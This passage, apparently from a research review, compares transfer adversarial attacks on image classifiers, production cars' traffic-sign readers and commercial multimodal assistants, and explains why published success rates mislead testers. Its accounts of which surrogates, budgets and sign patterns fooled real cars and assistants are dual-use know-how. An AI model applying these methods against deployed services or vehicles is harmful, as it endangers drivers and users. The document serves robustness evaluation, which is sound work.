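Voting lowers an attack's success rate from 30% to 0.189 + 0.027 = 21.6% when p = 0.3, but raises it from 60% to 0.432 + 0.216 = 64.8% when p = 0.6. The break-even point is 50%. Under independence, voting keeps the ranking of attacks the same but widens the gap between these two from 30 points to 43.

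Independence is a poor assumption for adversarial images, because every model receives the same altered image and the attacker has chosen the alteration to fool as many models as possible. If the three models always fail on the same images, voting leaves the error rate at 30%. If instead 20% of the images fool all three models, and each model fails independently on enough of the rest to bring its total error rate to 30%, the majority vote is wrong 23.4% of the time.

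The ensemble's error rate can also fall outside the range between 21.6% and 30%. It is zero if no picture fools more than one model, and 45% if every picture that fools any model fools exactly two. To predict how the ensemble will do, a tester therefore needs to know which pictures fool which models, not only that the attack fools each model 30% of the time.

Many ensembles average probabilities instead of counting votes, so one model's extreme probability can outweigh two moderate ones. With two classes, if two models give the correct class 60% each and the third gives it 1%, the average is about 40% and the ensemble is wrong, even though most of its members are right.

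Experiments confirm that a mix of models isn't automatically a strong defence. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested an ensemble of one adversarially trained network and one ordinary network. The ensemble ranked second on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores models against attackers with full access to them. Yet six of the transfer attacks fooled it more often than they fooled much older, lower-ranked models with plain adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ordinary member made the ensemble vulnerable, since their surrogates were ordinary networks too. Another of their results fits this explanation: the attacks generally fooled a robust Swin-L, the same kind of transformer as the ensemble's robust member, less often than they fooled the ensemble. However, they did not test the ordinary member alone.

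*PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) compared a single adversarially trained model with two adversarially trained ensembles whose members were also trained to make different mistakes. On CIFAR-10, under the strongest of 264 transfer attacks, the ensembles kept 59.6% and 66.7% accuracy, while the single model kept 68.8%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the better ensemble beat the single model by 6 points. Training the members to make different mistakes protected the ensembles much less than fully independent errors would have.

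Providers rarely say how many models produce an answer, so the claim that a service resists transfer because it is an ensemble is usually based on the low success rate it is meant to explain. Preprocessing or robust training could also produce a low rate.

### Robust training

Adversarial training makes a model rely less on cues that small changes to an image can disturb. If the target was trained this way but the surrogate still relies on those cues, the surrogate's gradients point towards changes that have little effect on the target.

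Djilani and colleagues isolated this effect by sending the same attacks to two ResNet-50 models, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training, using 5,000 ImageNet pictures and a budget of 4/255. LGV, which makes images on several slightly retrained copies of a surrogate, succeeded 90.1% of the time on the ordinary model and 2.9% on the robust one, where no other pure transfer attack did better. At 16/255, every pure transfer attack stayed below 20% on the robust model. On four much larger models with more elaborate robust training, no pure transfer attack reached 1.2% at 4/255.

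They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the model's own answer, which keeps ordinary mistakes out of the success rate. This matters more for robust models, which often make more mistakes on unaltered pictures. Zhao and colleagues report that PGD succeeded 22.1% of the time on one such model, but the model already got 22.2% of the unaltered pictures wrong. On another, both figures were 18.6%, so the reported success rates for these two models are almost certainly just their ordinary mistakes.

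The best surrogate depends on how the target was trained. Djilani and colleagues made images on two versions of the same WideResNet, one ordinary and one robust. GHOST, an attack that randomly varies the surrogate as it works, gave these results:

| Surrogate | Ordinary ResNet-50 target | Robust Swin-L target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 49.4% | 0.5% |
| Robust | 18.0% | 8.2% |

Across all the attacks tested, ordinary surrogates did better by an average of 35 points against the ordinary target, while robust surrogates did better by about 6 points against robust targets. The gradients of robust targets were also more similar to those of robust surrogates, even when the architectures differed. This supports Demontis and colleagues' view that transfer depends on how closely the gradients agree. A ranking of surrogates based on ordinary public models could therefore be the reverse of the correct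 one for a service that uses a robustly trained model.

Matching the surrogate to the target raises the rate, but usually not to a high level. The best result against the Swin-L model was 12.6%, from BASES, an attack that also used queries.

PubDef is a defence designed specifically against attacks transferred from public models. It assumes that an attacker can download public models but can't train one or send many queries. PubDef trains the defended model on clean images and on PGD images made using a few public models that were trained in different ways. The evaluation used 11 attacks on each of 24 public models, and the reported accuracy is for the most successful of the 264 combinations.

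| ImageNet model | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy under the strongest transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| PubDef | 78.6% | 63.0% |

PubDef had been trained against only three of the 264 combinations. Its accuracy was 70.6% under the strongest of those three, and the attacks left out of its training lowered it by only 7.6 points more. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that transfer attacks resemble one another more than researchers had thought. PubDef and ordinary models differ by less than two points in accuracy on unaltered pictures, which is a concern for testers because a service could have this defence without any sign of it in normal use.

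The 36.2% for adversarial training means that the strongest attack fooled the model on about 43% of the pictures it had classified correctly, which looks hard to reconcile with transfer rates below 3%. In Djilani and colleagues' tests, AutoAttack, which has full access to the target, fooled a ResNet-50 from the same 2020 work 44% of the time. So at least one public surrogate was about as useful to an attacker as the target itself. The target and the 12 robust surrogates all came from RobustBench, so one of the surrogates may have been the target or a closely related model. Robust training greatly reduces the success of attack images made on ordinary surrogates, but a company that deploys a robust model anyone can download may lose most of that protection.

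An attacker with full access reduces PubDef's accuracy to zero, and one who trains a private surrogate may get around it. Its developers tested it with a budget of 4/255, the maximum change to each pixel value. When Zhao and colleagues attacked it at 16/255, success rates ranged from 47% to 99%. At the same budget, all but one attack succeeded 22% to 26% of the time on a model adversarially trained against changes of up to 8/255. The exception, RFA, used a robust surrogate and succeeded 62% of the time. How two defences compare can therefore depend on the budget and on which surrogates the test includes.

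### Evidence from real services

Preprocessing is the only one of these causes that researchers have isolated on commercial systems, largely because outsiders can filter an image before sending it but cannot retrain the provider's model or remove one member of an ensemble. They have measured the effects of added filters and a scaling weakness, but not the full effect of a provider's own pipeline.

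The evidence on training data, labels, ensembles and robust training comes from stand-ins, and studies of real services provide only indirect evidence on these causes. For example, GAPF changed Google's top label 94% of the time but had a success rate of only 23.4% on a model with adversarial training, and most of that 23.4% was images the model misclassified even without an attack. The scoring on Google was lenient, but the difference is large enough that the service probably did not have comparable robust training when Zhao and colleagues tested it.

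Services that train classifiers on a customer's pictures could help testers study the effects of training data and labels separately. A tester could upload two training sets that differ only in their photographs, or only in how finely they divide the labels, and attack both resulting classifiers with the same images. The provider's preprocessing and training method would stay hidden but would probably be the same for both classifiers.

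## Testing a whole system: traffic sign recognition in cars

A car's sign reader processes many pictures of the same sign as the car approaches, and other software turns the results into one symbol on the dashboard. A transfer rate measured on single pictures covers only the first part of that process. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested the whole process on four production cars from 2023 and 2024. Attacks that had done well on public models almost always failed, but two versions worked every time against one car.

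Sign readers use an object detector, which finds and labels every object in a scene, whereas a classifier gives one label to a whole picture. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reports that signs altered to fool a classifier, which received a cropped picture of the sign, did not fool two standard detectors. Later attacks targeted detectors directly. A few researchers also tested real cars, and *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports consistent success against a commercial system. But each test covered a single car model, so nobody knew how general the results were.

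### Four cars and thirty combinations

A hiding attack puts a printed pattern on a real sign so that the system misses it. An appearing attack uses a pattern to make the system detect a sign where there is none. People can plainly see both kinds of pattern, so the usual limit of 16/255 doesn't apply.

Wang, Xie and colleagues chose the three published hiding attacks that had already transferred between models in the physical world:

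- RP2, from Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*.
- SIB, from *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018).
- FTE, from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022).

The researchers recreated each attack on two public surrogate detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, for STOP signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. The four cars had five sign recognition functions between them, because not every car recognises both signs. Three attacks, two surrogates and five functions make 30 combinations. The researchers drove past each altered sign three times at 5 mph in a rooftop car park. An attack succeeded if the car didn't display the correct sign.

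Twenty-eight combinations failed on all three drives. The other two, both against the same car's STOP sign function, succeeded on all three. That makes six successes in 90 drives, or 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

Three drives are weak evidence about a single combination, because an attack that works 30% of the time would still fail three times in a row about a third of the time. The 84 failures together are stronger evidence, because if each attack worked on 5% of drives, the chance of 84 failures in a row would be only about 1%.

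Every attack on a speed limit sign failed. FTE's developers had reported hiding a 40 km/h sign from a new car, but that success did not carry over to these cars, though the signs were also different.

### What the published average measured

The 51.6% is the mean of three rates that measure rather different things.

| Attack | Original surrogate | Published rate | What the rate covers |
|---|---|---|---|
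| RP2 | YOLO v2 | 18.9% | 47 of 249 outdoor video frames, on Faster R-CNN |
| SIB | YOLO v3 or Faster R-CNN | 46.1% | The mean of eight outdoor rates on public detectors, from 9% to 78% |
| FTE | YOLO v5 | 89.8% | The mean of four public detectors trained on the same sign pictures as the surrogate |

Each rate depends heavily on the conditions. The RP2 stickers fooled Faster R-CNN in 58.9% of frames indoors, three times the outdoor rate. SIB patterns made on Faster R-CNN averaged 71% outdoors, while those made on YOLO v3 averaged 21%. The papers also used different confidence thresholds, and a higher threshold makes it easier to hide a sign. Eykholt and colleagues ignored detections below 80% on Faster R-CNN, while *Seeing isn't Believing* used 50% on its public targets.

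The published rates are percentages of video frames, while the 6.67% is a percentage of drives, and some of the surrogates also changed. The difference between 51.6% and 6.67% is therefore not a reliable measure of how much success rates fall when attacks move from a public model to a car. Still, a forecast of 51.6% would have greatly overestimated the average success rate on these cars.

The published rates would also have underestimated the worst case. RP2 had the lowest published rate, 18.9%, yet it was one of the two attacks that worked on all three drives in the vulnerable car. If each drive had that chance of success, this would happen only 0.7% of the time. A manufacturer that tested only the attacks with the best public results could have missed this weakness.

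The same STOP function recognised the sign in the other four altered versions. This is a rough control, since it suggests that the car does not miss every sign with something stuck on it. The two successful patterns might still have worked because they covered a more important part of the sign. A test with meaningless stickers of the same shape could check this.

### Spatial memorization

Wang, Xie and colleagues found a feature in several of the cars, which they call spatial memorization, that helps explain the low average. Once the system detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and location until the car has finished responding to it, normally by passing it. When they showed a car a STOP sign for one second, hid it and waited 60 seconds, the car still had the sign in memory.

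With spatial memorization, one brief detection of the sign can defeat a hiding attack. Eykholt and colleagues had earlier expected a real system to act on the majority of its predictions, so that a few frames in which the detector recognised the sign would not matter.

Suppose a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and a hiding attack works 90% of the time at each. The attack has to work at all ten:

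0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

The attack succeeds in only 35% of approaches, but it would succeed in more than 99% if the car took a majority vote over the same ten moments.

For an appearing attack, memory has the opposite effect, because the car needs to detect the false sign only once. If the attack works just 10% of the time at each moment, it fails on the whole approach only if it fails at all ten moments:

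1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

A false sign that the detector misses 90% of the time therefore gets into the car's memory in 65% of approaches.

An attack's average success rate over all frames doesn't show whether it succeeds against the whole system. In an example from the researchers' slides, an attack never works in the first half of a car's approach and always works in the second half. Its average is 50% whether it hides a sign or makes one appear, but against the whole system, the hiding attack succeeds 0% of the time and the appearing attack 100%.

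### Scoring an approach

To account for memory, Wang, Xie and colleagues divide the approach into segments of length v × t, where v is the car's speed and t is the shortest time the system needs to memorize a sign it has detected. A hiding attack must succeed in every segment, and an appearing attack in at least one. If the segments are independent, the success rates for the whole approach are

hiding = h₁ × h₂ × … × hₙ

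appearing = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − aₙ)

where h and a are the success rates in each segment.

Driving faster reduces the number of segments. If memorizing a sign takes half a second and the car can detect it from 25 metres away, the car has about 22 segments in which to memorize it at 5 mph, but only about four at 25 mph. A hiding attack that works 90% of the time in each segment would then succeed in 10% of approaches at 5 mph and 66% at 25 mph. The drives at 5 mph may therefore understate the danger of hiding attacks at normal road speeds, though speed can also blur the camera image and change the success rate in each segment.

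Tests at higher speeds need their own attack-free control runs. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) tested attacks on two small robot cars and found that the attacks' effects were harder to distinguish above 3 metres per second, because the cars' control became unstable.

The new metrics lowered the average success rate in earlier work from about 56% to about 7% when the attacker had full access to the detector. Transferred hiding attacks had an average success rate of about 13% under the new metrics. One design improvement that had seemed to add more than 20 percentage points added only about one at the system level.

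The metrics can also reverse the ranking of hiding and appearing attacks from the same paper. The table shows the ten-moment calculation applied to FTE's published transfer rates, using each detector's average rate at every moment. All figures are percentages.

| Detector | Hiding, per frame | Hiding, whole approach | Appearing, per frame | Appearing, whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 95.0 | 60 | 54.7 | Over 99 |
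| SSD | 95.4 | 62 | 28.2 | 96 |
| RetinaNet | 71.0 | 3 | 11.9 | 72 |
| CenterNet | 97.6 | 79 | 19.7 | 89 |

Hiding looks easier on all four detectors when the score counts frames, and harder on all four when it counts approaches.

### When the moments are not independent

The moments in a real approach share the same sticker, weather and camera, so their results are likely to be related. Suppose a hiding attack works throughout 90% of approaches and fails throughout the rest, perhaps because of glare. Its success rate at each moment is still 90%, but its success rate over whole approaches is 90% instead of 35%. At the other extreme, if every approach contains exactly one moment at which the attack fails, the rate over whole approaches is zero.

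If a false sign works 10% of the time at each of ten moments, the chance that it works at least once could be anywhere from 10% to 100%. The 35% and 65% figures are examples of the effect memory can have, and a tester needs results from complete approaches to know the true rates.

Attack success also varies with distance. *Seeing isn't Believing* hid a stop sign from its surrogate in 89% of frames at 20 to 25 metres but in 70% at 10 to 15 metres, because the sign was easier to detect close up. Using a separate rate for each segment accounts for this variation, but the segments are still not independent. Adding more frames doesn't solve this, because hundreds of frames from one drive may contain little more information than a few.

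Even if outcomes at different moments aren't independent, a hiding attack can't be easier than an appearing attack with the same success rate at each moment. Across approaches, the hiding attack's success rate is at most its lowest rate at any single moment, while the appearing attack's is at least its highest.

### Whether memory explains the results

Memory alone cannot explain which cars were vulnerable. The car without it resisted every attack, and the car that two attacks fooled every time had memory.

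The scoring rule may partly explain this. If a hiding attack fails whenever the car displays the correct sign, even briefly, then even a car without memory needs only one good detection to pass. Memory would then affect the car's later behavior more than its score. This could explain why the car without memory was no easier to fool, but not why the other car was so vulnerable.

The two patterns probably fooled the vulnerable car's detector at nearly every moment, because an attack that succeeded in 18.9% of independent frames would almost never hide a sign throughout one approach, let alone three. The cars may also have differed in their cameras, training data or preprocessing. Adjusting a public model's per-frame success rate for memory corrects how successes are counted, but it still assumes that the car's detector responds to the pattern as the public one does.

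The ten-moment calculation lowers FTE's average hiding rate from 89.8% to 51%, but FTE never worked against the cars' speed limit functions. Memory could account for much of the drop to zero only if there were far more moments or the per-moment rates on the cars were already lower.

The corrected average for transferred hiding attacks, about 13%, is much closer to the measured 6.67% than the original 51.6%. This is encouraging, but only two of the 30 combinations succeeded, so the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 22%, even if the combinations were independent. We also could not have predicted from a 13% average that two altered signs would fool one car's STOP function every time while the other 28 combinations never worked.

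### False signs on production cars

In a UC Irvine statement (2025), Ningfei Wang, the study's lead author, said that memory makes faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected". This was mainly a prediction from the metrics, because the car tests had concentrated on hiding signs.

Later that year, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested false signs on production cars in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. Their attack, DiffSign, uses an image generator to make a poster that looks like graffiti or an advertisement but is detected as a traffic sign. They made the posters using YOLO v5 and drove two cars past them, ten times for each scenario. Between runs, they moved the car away until its memory had cleared. The cars displayed a false 5 km/h limit or "Children Crossing" sign on 97% of drives.

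Results on public models roughly predicted success on the cars in this case. In outdoor videos, the false speed limit worked in 84% of frames on Faster R-CNN, which DiffSign had not used to make the poster. Because the cars have several chances to detect the poster and keep any success in memory, the metrics would predict a rate near 100% on them. A strong attack might also reach that rate without memory, so the result doesn't isolate memory's effect.

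The test drives used two cars and two kinds of sign, and took place on one sunny afternoon. They don't confirm the paper's suggestion that its STOP sign attack, which worked in 47.8% of frames at night, could reach a 100% success rate at the system level. Two of the researchers had also worked on the earlier study, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

A good control would be to drive the cars past posters that look similar but do not target a detector. Ma and colleagues made such posters for digital tests by removing the part of their method that optimises for detection, and the speed limit attack's success rate fell to 0.3%. Using these posters in the road tests would show whether the cars' sign recognition systems mistake colourful posters in general for signs.

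### A false sign that appears too late

Even if a car detects a false sign, it may not drive differently. Ma and colleagues tested false stop signs in a driving simulator. The simulated car stopped for DiffSign in all ten runs, but in none of the ten runs for SIB or for either of two versions of NDD, another attack that uses an image generator.

The per-frame success rates would not have predicted such a complete difference. One version of NDD, which kept the word "STOP" on the image, averaged 45.8% across eight public detectors, and SIB averaged 17.0%. If each approach gave ten independent chances of detection, those rates would produce at least one detection in more than 99% of approaches for that version of NDD and 84% for SIB.

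Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to detection distance. In their outdoor comparison, the detector recognised SIB's pattern only from about 15 metres away, but DiffSign's from as far as 30 metres. If the system detects a false sign just before the car passes it, a symbol may appear on the dashboard, but too late for the car to brake. An attack's effects on the dashboard and on the car's behaviour therefore need separate scores, even for the same drive.

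### Recent tests that stop at the model

Newer papers still often report results only for public models. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) report success rates of up to 90% for patterns around the edge of a sign. They also tested printed versions from several distances and angles. These tests used sign classifiers, so they don't show whether a car would miss the sign the whole time it was approaching.

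*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes RP2 stickers on a real speed limit sign. Four ordinary classifiers, each tested on photographs from four distances, misread the sign in 10 of 16 cases. The distances ranged from 4.58 metres down to 76 centimetres. A car travelling at 25 mph covers that range in about a third of a second, and a system with memory would probably have had many chances to detect the sign before that.

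*The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) tests an infrared LED display in front of real signs, at a more realistic range of 5 to 20 metres. In a control test with the LEDs off, the display did not cause errors. The reported results are again for public classifiers, but a test on a car could use the same control to separate the effect of the attack from that of blocking part of the sign.

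## Testing commercial multimodal assistants

Like a car's sign reader, a multimodal assistant runs several components in sequence. In the open versions, an image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers called features, and a small network converts these into input for a language model, which writes the answer. Commercial assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini presumably work similarly, but their makers don't disclose the encoders.

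For an attacker, a commercial multimodal assistant differs from a labelling service in two ways. The assistant can answer with any sentence, so the attacker can try to make it describe the content of a different, chosen picture instead of returning a label from a list. Its hidden image encoder may also resemble a public one. Several open assistants use a version of CLIP, a public encoder trained to match pictures with captions. If a commercial encoder responds to pictures similarly, attack images made using CLIP may work on it too.

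Attacks on LLaVA, an open assistant whose encoder is CLIP ViT-L/14, succeed much more often when the surrogate closely matches that encoder. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, used their attack, GDA, to make untargeted adversarial images on four public encoders. The images led LLaVA to misdescribe 55.4% of pictures when the surrogate was LLaVA's own encoder, 36.6% with a smaller CLIP, 34.2% with SigLIP (another encoder trained on captions) and 19.6% with DINOv2, which was trained on pictures alone.

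Even a perfect match doesn't guarantee success, because the language model also affects the answer. OpenFlamingo uses the same encoder as LLaVA, but GDA made OpenFlamingo misdescribe 99.8% of pictures. Zhang and colleagues also compared the fifth of each picture that mattered most to LLaVA's answer with the fifth that its encoder alone emphasised. The overlap was only 11% of the area the two selections covered together. Two random selections would overlap just as much, since on average they would share 4% of the picture and together cover 36%.

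Extra reasoning by the language model seems to offer little protection. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial assistants with their "thinking" modes on and off. The success rates of four attacks changed by less than four percentage points. If the encoder has already represented a panda as a dog, the language model lacks the information it needs to correct the error.

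### Pulling one picture's features towards another's

Most recent attacks on assistants are targeted. The attacker takes a source picture and a target picture, and alters the source until public encoders give the two similar features. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose an encoder describes each picture with two numbers, and gives the source picture (1, 0) and the target picture (0, 1). Their similarity is 0. If adding a faint pattern to the source changes its features to (0.6, 0.8), its similarity to the target rises to 0.8, although a person still sees the source picture.

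With several surrogate encoders f₁ to fₘ, the attacker looks for the altered picture x′ that maximises

cos(f₁(x′), f₁(t)) + … + cos(fₘ(x′), fₘ(t))

where t is the target picture and x′ stays within the perturbation budget of the source. The steps resemble PGD's, with similarity in place of a classifier's loss.

Using several encoders discourages changes that work on only one of them. When Yuan and colleagues replaced three CLIP encoders with one, the success rate of an attack called M-Attack fell from 23% to 2% on GPT-5.4, from 27% to 2% on Gemini 3 Flash, and from 49% to 1% on Claude Opus 4.6. A published success rate therefore means little without a list of the surrogates used.

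Newer attacks, such as Jia and colleagues' IAU-FOA from October 2026, also match parts of the two pictures and vary the altered picture during the attack. IAU-FOA groups small patches of each picture into ten clusters and matches the clusters that correspond best. At every step, it also brightens, darkens and tints copies of the altered picture so that the change doesn't depend on exact colours. On 100 image pairs and six commercial assistants, its average success rate fell from 85.5% to 69.2% without the cluster matching, and to 67.5% without the brightness and colour changes.

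### From Bard to "over 90%"

*How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of a commercial assistant. Its untargeted attack pushed a picture's features away from their original values. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), the attack succeeded on 22% of image descriptions.

Two years later, the title of the paper that introduced M-Attack claimed an "over 90% success rate" against OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. M-Attack is targeted, so this was a big advance on the Bard result. But in Jia and colleagues' comparison, M-Attack averaged only 34.8% on six later commercial assistants, and its best result was 53.5%, on Claude Opus 4.8.

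The two figures don't contradict each other, because none of the models in the title were among those six. The newer models may be harder to fool, but part of the drop from 90% to 35% may come from the judge, the similarity cut-off or the surrogates, so it doesn't show how much assistants have improved.

### Eight attacks on seventeen assistants

Jia and colleagues provide the broadest comparison of open and commercial assistants. They ran eight targeted attacks on the same 1,000 pairs of source and target pictures, with a budget of 16/255 for every attack except AdvDiffVLM, and used a judge model to score the assistants' descriptions. They first tested six open and six commercial assistants. In August 2026 they added five newer commercial assistants, but ran only the three best attacks on them. The table gives average success rates in percent.

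| Attack | Six open models | Six commercial models | Five newer commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| COA | 0.2 | 0.1 | |
| AnyAttack | 1.2 | 0.6 | |
| AdvDiffVLM | 28.9 | 15.9 | |
| M-Attack | 59.2 | 34.8 | |
| FOA-Attack | 63.4 | 39.7 | |
| M-Attack-v2 | 74.7 | 53.7 | 41.7 |
| MPCAttack | 78.5 | 58.9 | 45.2 |
| IAU-FOA | 86.3 | 75.0 | 66.7 |

The ranking by average success rate is the same on open and commercial models, but the rates themselves differ. As a forecast, M-Attack-v2's open-model average would have been 21 points too high for the first commercial set and 33 for the second.

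The drop in success rate from open to commercial models varies by attack, so no single correction would fix the forecasts. On the first commercial set, M-Attack kept 59% of its open-model success rate, M-Attack-v2 kept 72%, and IAU-FOA kept 87%. The better attacks kept more, so a correction based on older attacks would underestimate the danger from a new one.

The perfect ranking is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the gaps are wide and several of these attacks build on one another. Only M-Attack-v2 and MPCAttack changed places from one assistant to another, and they were also the closest together of the stronger attacks on the open models. MPCAttack's average lead of 5 points on the first commercial set comes almost entirely from Google's two models, where it led by 15 and 17 points. On the other four, the two attacks were within a point of each other. A correct average ranking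 may therefore not help a tester choose between two attacks for a particular assistant.

All these public targets are assistants too, some with tens of billions of parameters. The result supports using open assistants to rank attacks on commercial ones, but it is not direct evidence about ImageNet classifiers.

### Tuning on the targets

IAU-FOA had an advantage on the first commercial set because Jia and colleagues chose three of its settings, including the number of clusters, by comparing success rates on those same six assistants. Since this tuning used the targets' responses, the attack was not strictly zero-query, and the 75.0% may be somewhat inflated.

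IAU-FOA scored 85.5% on the 100 image pairs used for tuning and 75.0% on 1,000 pairs. The drop is probably due to the smaller set being easier rather than to overfitting, since M-Attack-v2 and MPCAttack also scored about 10 points higher on 100 pairs than on 1,000.

The August models are a fairer check because they were not used in the tuning. On these models, IAU-FOA lost 8 points on average, while M-Attack-v2 lost 12 and MPCAttack nearly 14. If tuning had given IAU-FOA much of its lead, it should have lost more than the other attacks. But three of the five new models were versions of GPT-5.6, so the averages give OpenAI more weight than before. Grouping the results by company, again in percent, removes this problem.

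| Models | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 41.9 | 42.2 | 68.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Sol and Terra | 28.8 | 28.8 | 58.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 | 67.7 | 67.3 | 78.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9 | 68.3 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 3.5 Flash | 51.6 | 67.4 | 78.3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3 | 71.3 | 81.2 |

All three attacks lose about 3 points when each company counts equally, so there is no sign that tuning on the targets gave IAU-FOA a large advantage. The check isn't perfect, because a company may reuse an old model's image encoder in a newer one, and settings tuned on the old model would then also suit the new one.

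A single success rate for commercial assistants can be misleading. In the same table, MPCAttack's August average is 45.2%, but no assistant had a rate near that. The attack succeeded 29% of the time on the GPT-5.6 models and about 70% of the time on the other two.

The open-model averages may be too high, because one of the five surrogates was InternVL3-1B and two of the six open targets were larger InternVL3 models. Leaving out those two targets changes the averages of the three best attacks by less than 1.5 points, so this overlap explains little of the gap.

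### A second group's results

Yuan and colleagues ran three of the same attacks on a different set of six open and six commercial assistants. The results agree closely for the two commercial models included in both studies.

| Attack | GPT-5.4, Jia | GPT-5.4, Yuan | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Jia | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Yuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 21.9 | 23.4 | 42.5 | 42.1 |
| FOA-Attack | 29.6 | 27.3 | 47.4 | 49.2 |
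| M-Attack-v2 | 38.3 | 37.9 | 63.0 | 62.9 |

Both groups used GPT-4o as the judge, a cut-off of 0.5, the same budget and pictures from the same two public collections. Yuan and colleagues used three CLIP surrogates and Jia and colleagues used five varied ones, but this apparently made little difference to these attacks. So published rates can be reproducible when two groups keep nearly everything else the same.

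Success rates for the same attack can differ widely when studies use different settings. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, AdvDiffVLM succeeded on 27.7% of pairs in Jia and colleagues' study but only 1% in Yuan and colleagues' study. Jia and colleagues used the attack's original settings, which allow changes beyond the 16/255 limit, while Yuan and colleagues held every attack to that limit. The 1% figure comes from only 100 pairs, but the difference is too large to be explained by chance.

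The three attacks also rank in the same order on all twelve of Yuan and colleagues' models. But the gap between open and commercial models is 7 to 10 points, compared with 21 to 24 in the other study. The commercial averages are almost identical in the two studies, so the difference comes from the open models. M-Attack-v2 averages 60.6% on one open set and 74.7% on the other.

One open model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, was harder to fool with these attacks than any of the commercial ones. M-Attack-v2 succeeded on it 30% of the time, compared with 38% on GPT-5.4 and 65% on Claude Opus 4.6. How a company releases a model has no fixed relationship to how easy the model is to fool, so testing different open models could erase or reverse the gap between open and commercial models.

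The results on Gemma also show why targeted tests need a control. Four weak attacks that scored 0 to 2% on every other model scored 9 to 16% on Gemma. Its descriptions may be vague enough that the judge finds some resemblance between unrelated pictures. If so, perhaps half of M-Attack's 19% on Gemma is unrelated to the attack. Comparing the description of each unaltered source picture with that of its target would show how often the judge finds a match without any attack.

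### Untargeted attacks and their settings

Zhang and colleagues provide evidence on untargeted attacks. GDA uses a caption to find the parts of a picture that matter most and concentrates its changes there. A judge model then decides whether the assistant's description still fits the original picture. Any two of the four candidate judges agreed on 84 to 98% of a sample of 100. All figures are success rates in percent, and Attack-Bard is the researchers' name for the 2023 attack.

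| Target | Surrogates | Attack-Bard | VT-Attack | GDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | One | 38.4 | 46.0 | 55.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | One | 25.0 | 31.4 | 39.0 |
| InternVL3 | One | 24.2 | 31.6 | 41.2 |
| GPT-4o | Three, with varied inputs | 45.7 | 64.3 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Three, with varied inputs | 36.9 | 58.5 | 66.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | Three, with varied inputs | 53.3 | 63.7 | 81.7 |

The ranking is the same in every row. The researchers strengthened the attacks before using them on commercial targets, which makes the commercial assistants look far easier to fool than the open models. With one surrogate and no varied inputs, GDA succeeded 16.6% of the time on GPT-4o and 12.4% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, well below its rates on the open models. The stronger setup raised the GPT-4o rate almost fivefold. Only the rates from the weaker setup allow a fair comparison with the open models in the table.

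The same older attack also does much worse in a targeted test. Yuan and colleagues ran a version of the Bard attack against GPT-5.4 on 100 image pairs, and it never produced the chosen content. In the untargeted test here, it made GPT-5.4 give a wrong description 53.3% of the time, with half the nominal budget.

GDA's lead over the other attacks partly reflects its budget. The paper gives 8/255 for all of them, but for GDA this is an average over the picture. Every pixel may change by a fifth of that amount, and the relevant parts share the rest. If a quarter of the picture held all the relevant content, evenly spread, each pixel there could change by

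0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 8 × 4 = 27.2

on the scale of 255, while the rival attacks stay within 8. With a uniform limit, GDA's rate on LLaVA falls from 55.4% to 48.8%, only 3 points above VT-Attack. Concentrating the budget may be a sensible strategy, and GDA's pictures score about as well as the others on standard measures of visual quality. It still isn't a comparison under the same per-pixel limit.

Errors on unaltered pictures also complicate the comparison of open and commercial models. Zhang and colleagues asked assistants questions about text in pictures, using one surrogate for all of them. Under GDA, the reported rates averaged 72% for six open models and 41% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but they were already 50% and 18% on unaltered pictures. If these are plain error rates, the attack added about 22 points in each group. Because the open models had fewer right answers to begin with,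 they lost a larger share of them, about 44% compared with 27% for the commercial models, assuming that GDA never turned a wrong answer into a right one.

The same question applies to a case study in which GPT-4.1 misdiagnosed 61 of 100 chest X-rays altered with GDA. The four possible diagnoses included pairs that are hard to tell apart, so the model could also have a substantial error rate on unaltered X-rays. Without that rate, we can't tell how many of the 61 mistakes the attack caused.

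### Starting from an ImageNet classifier

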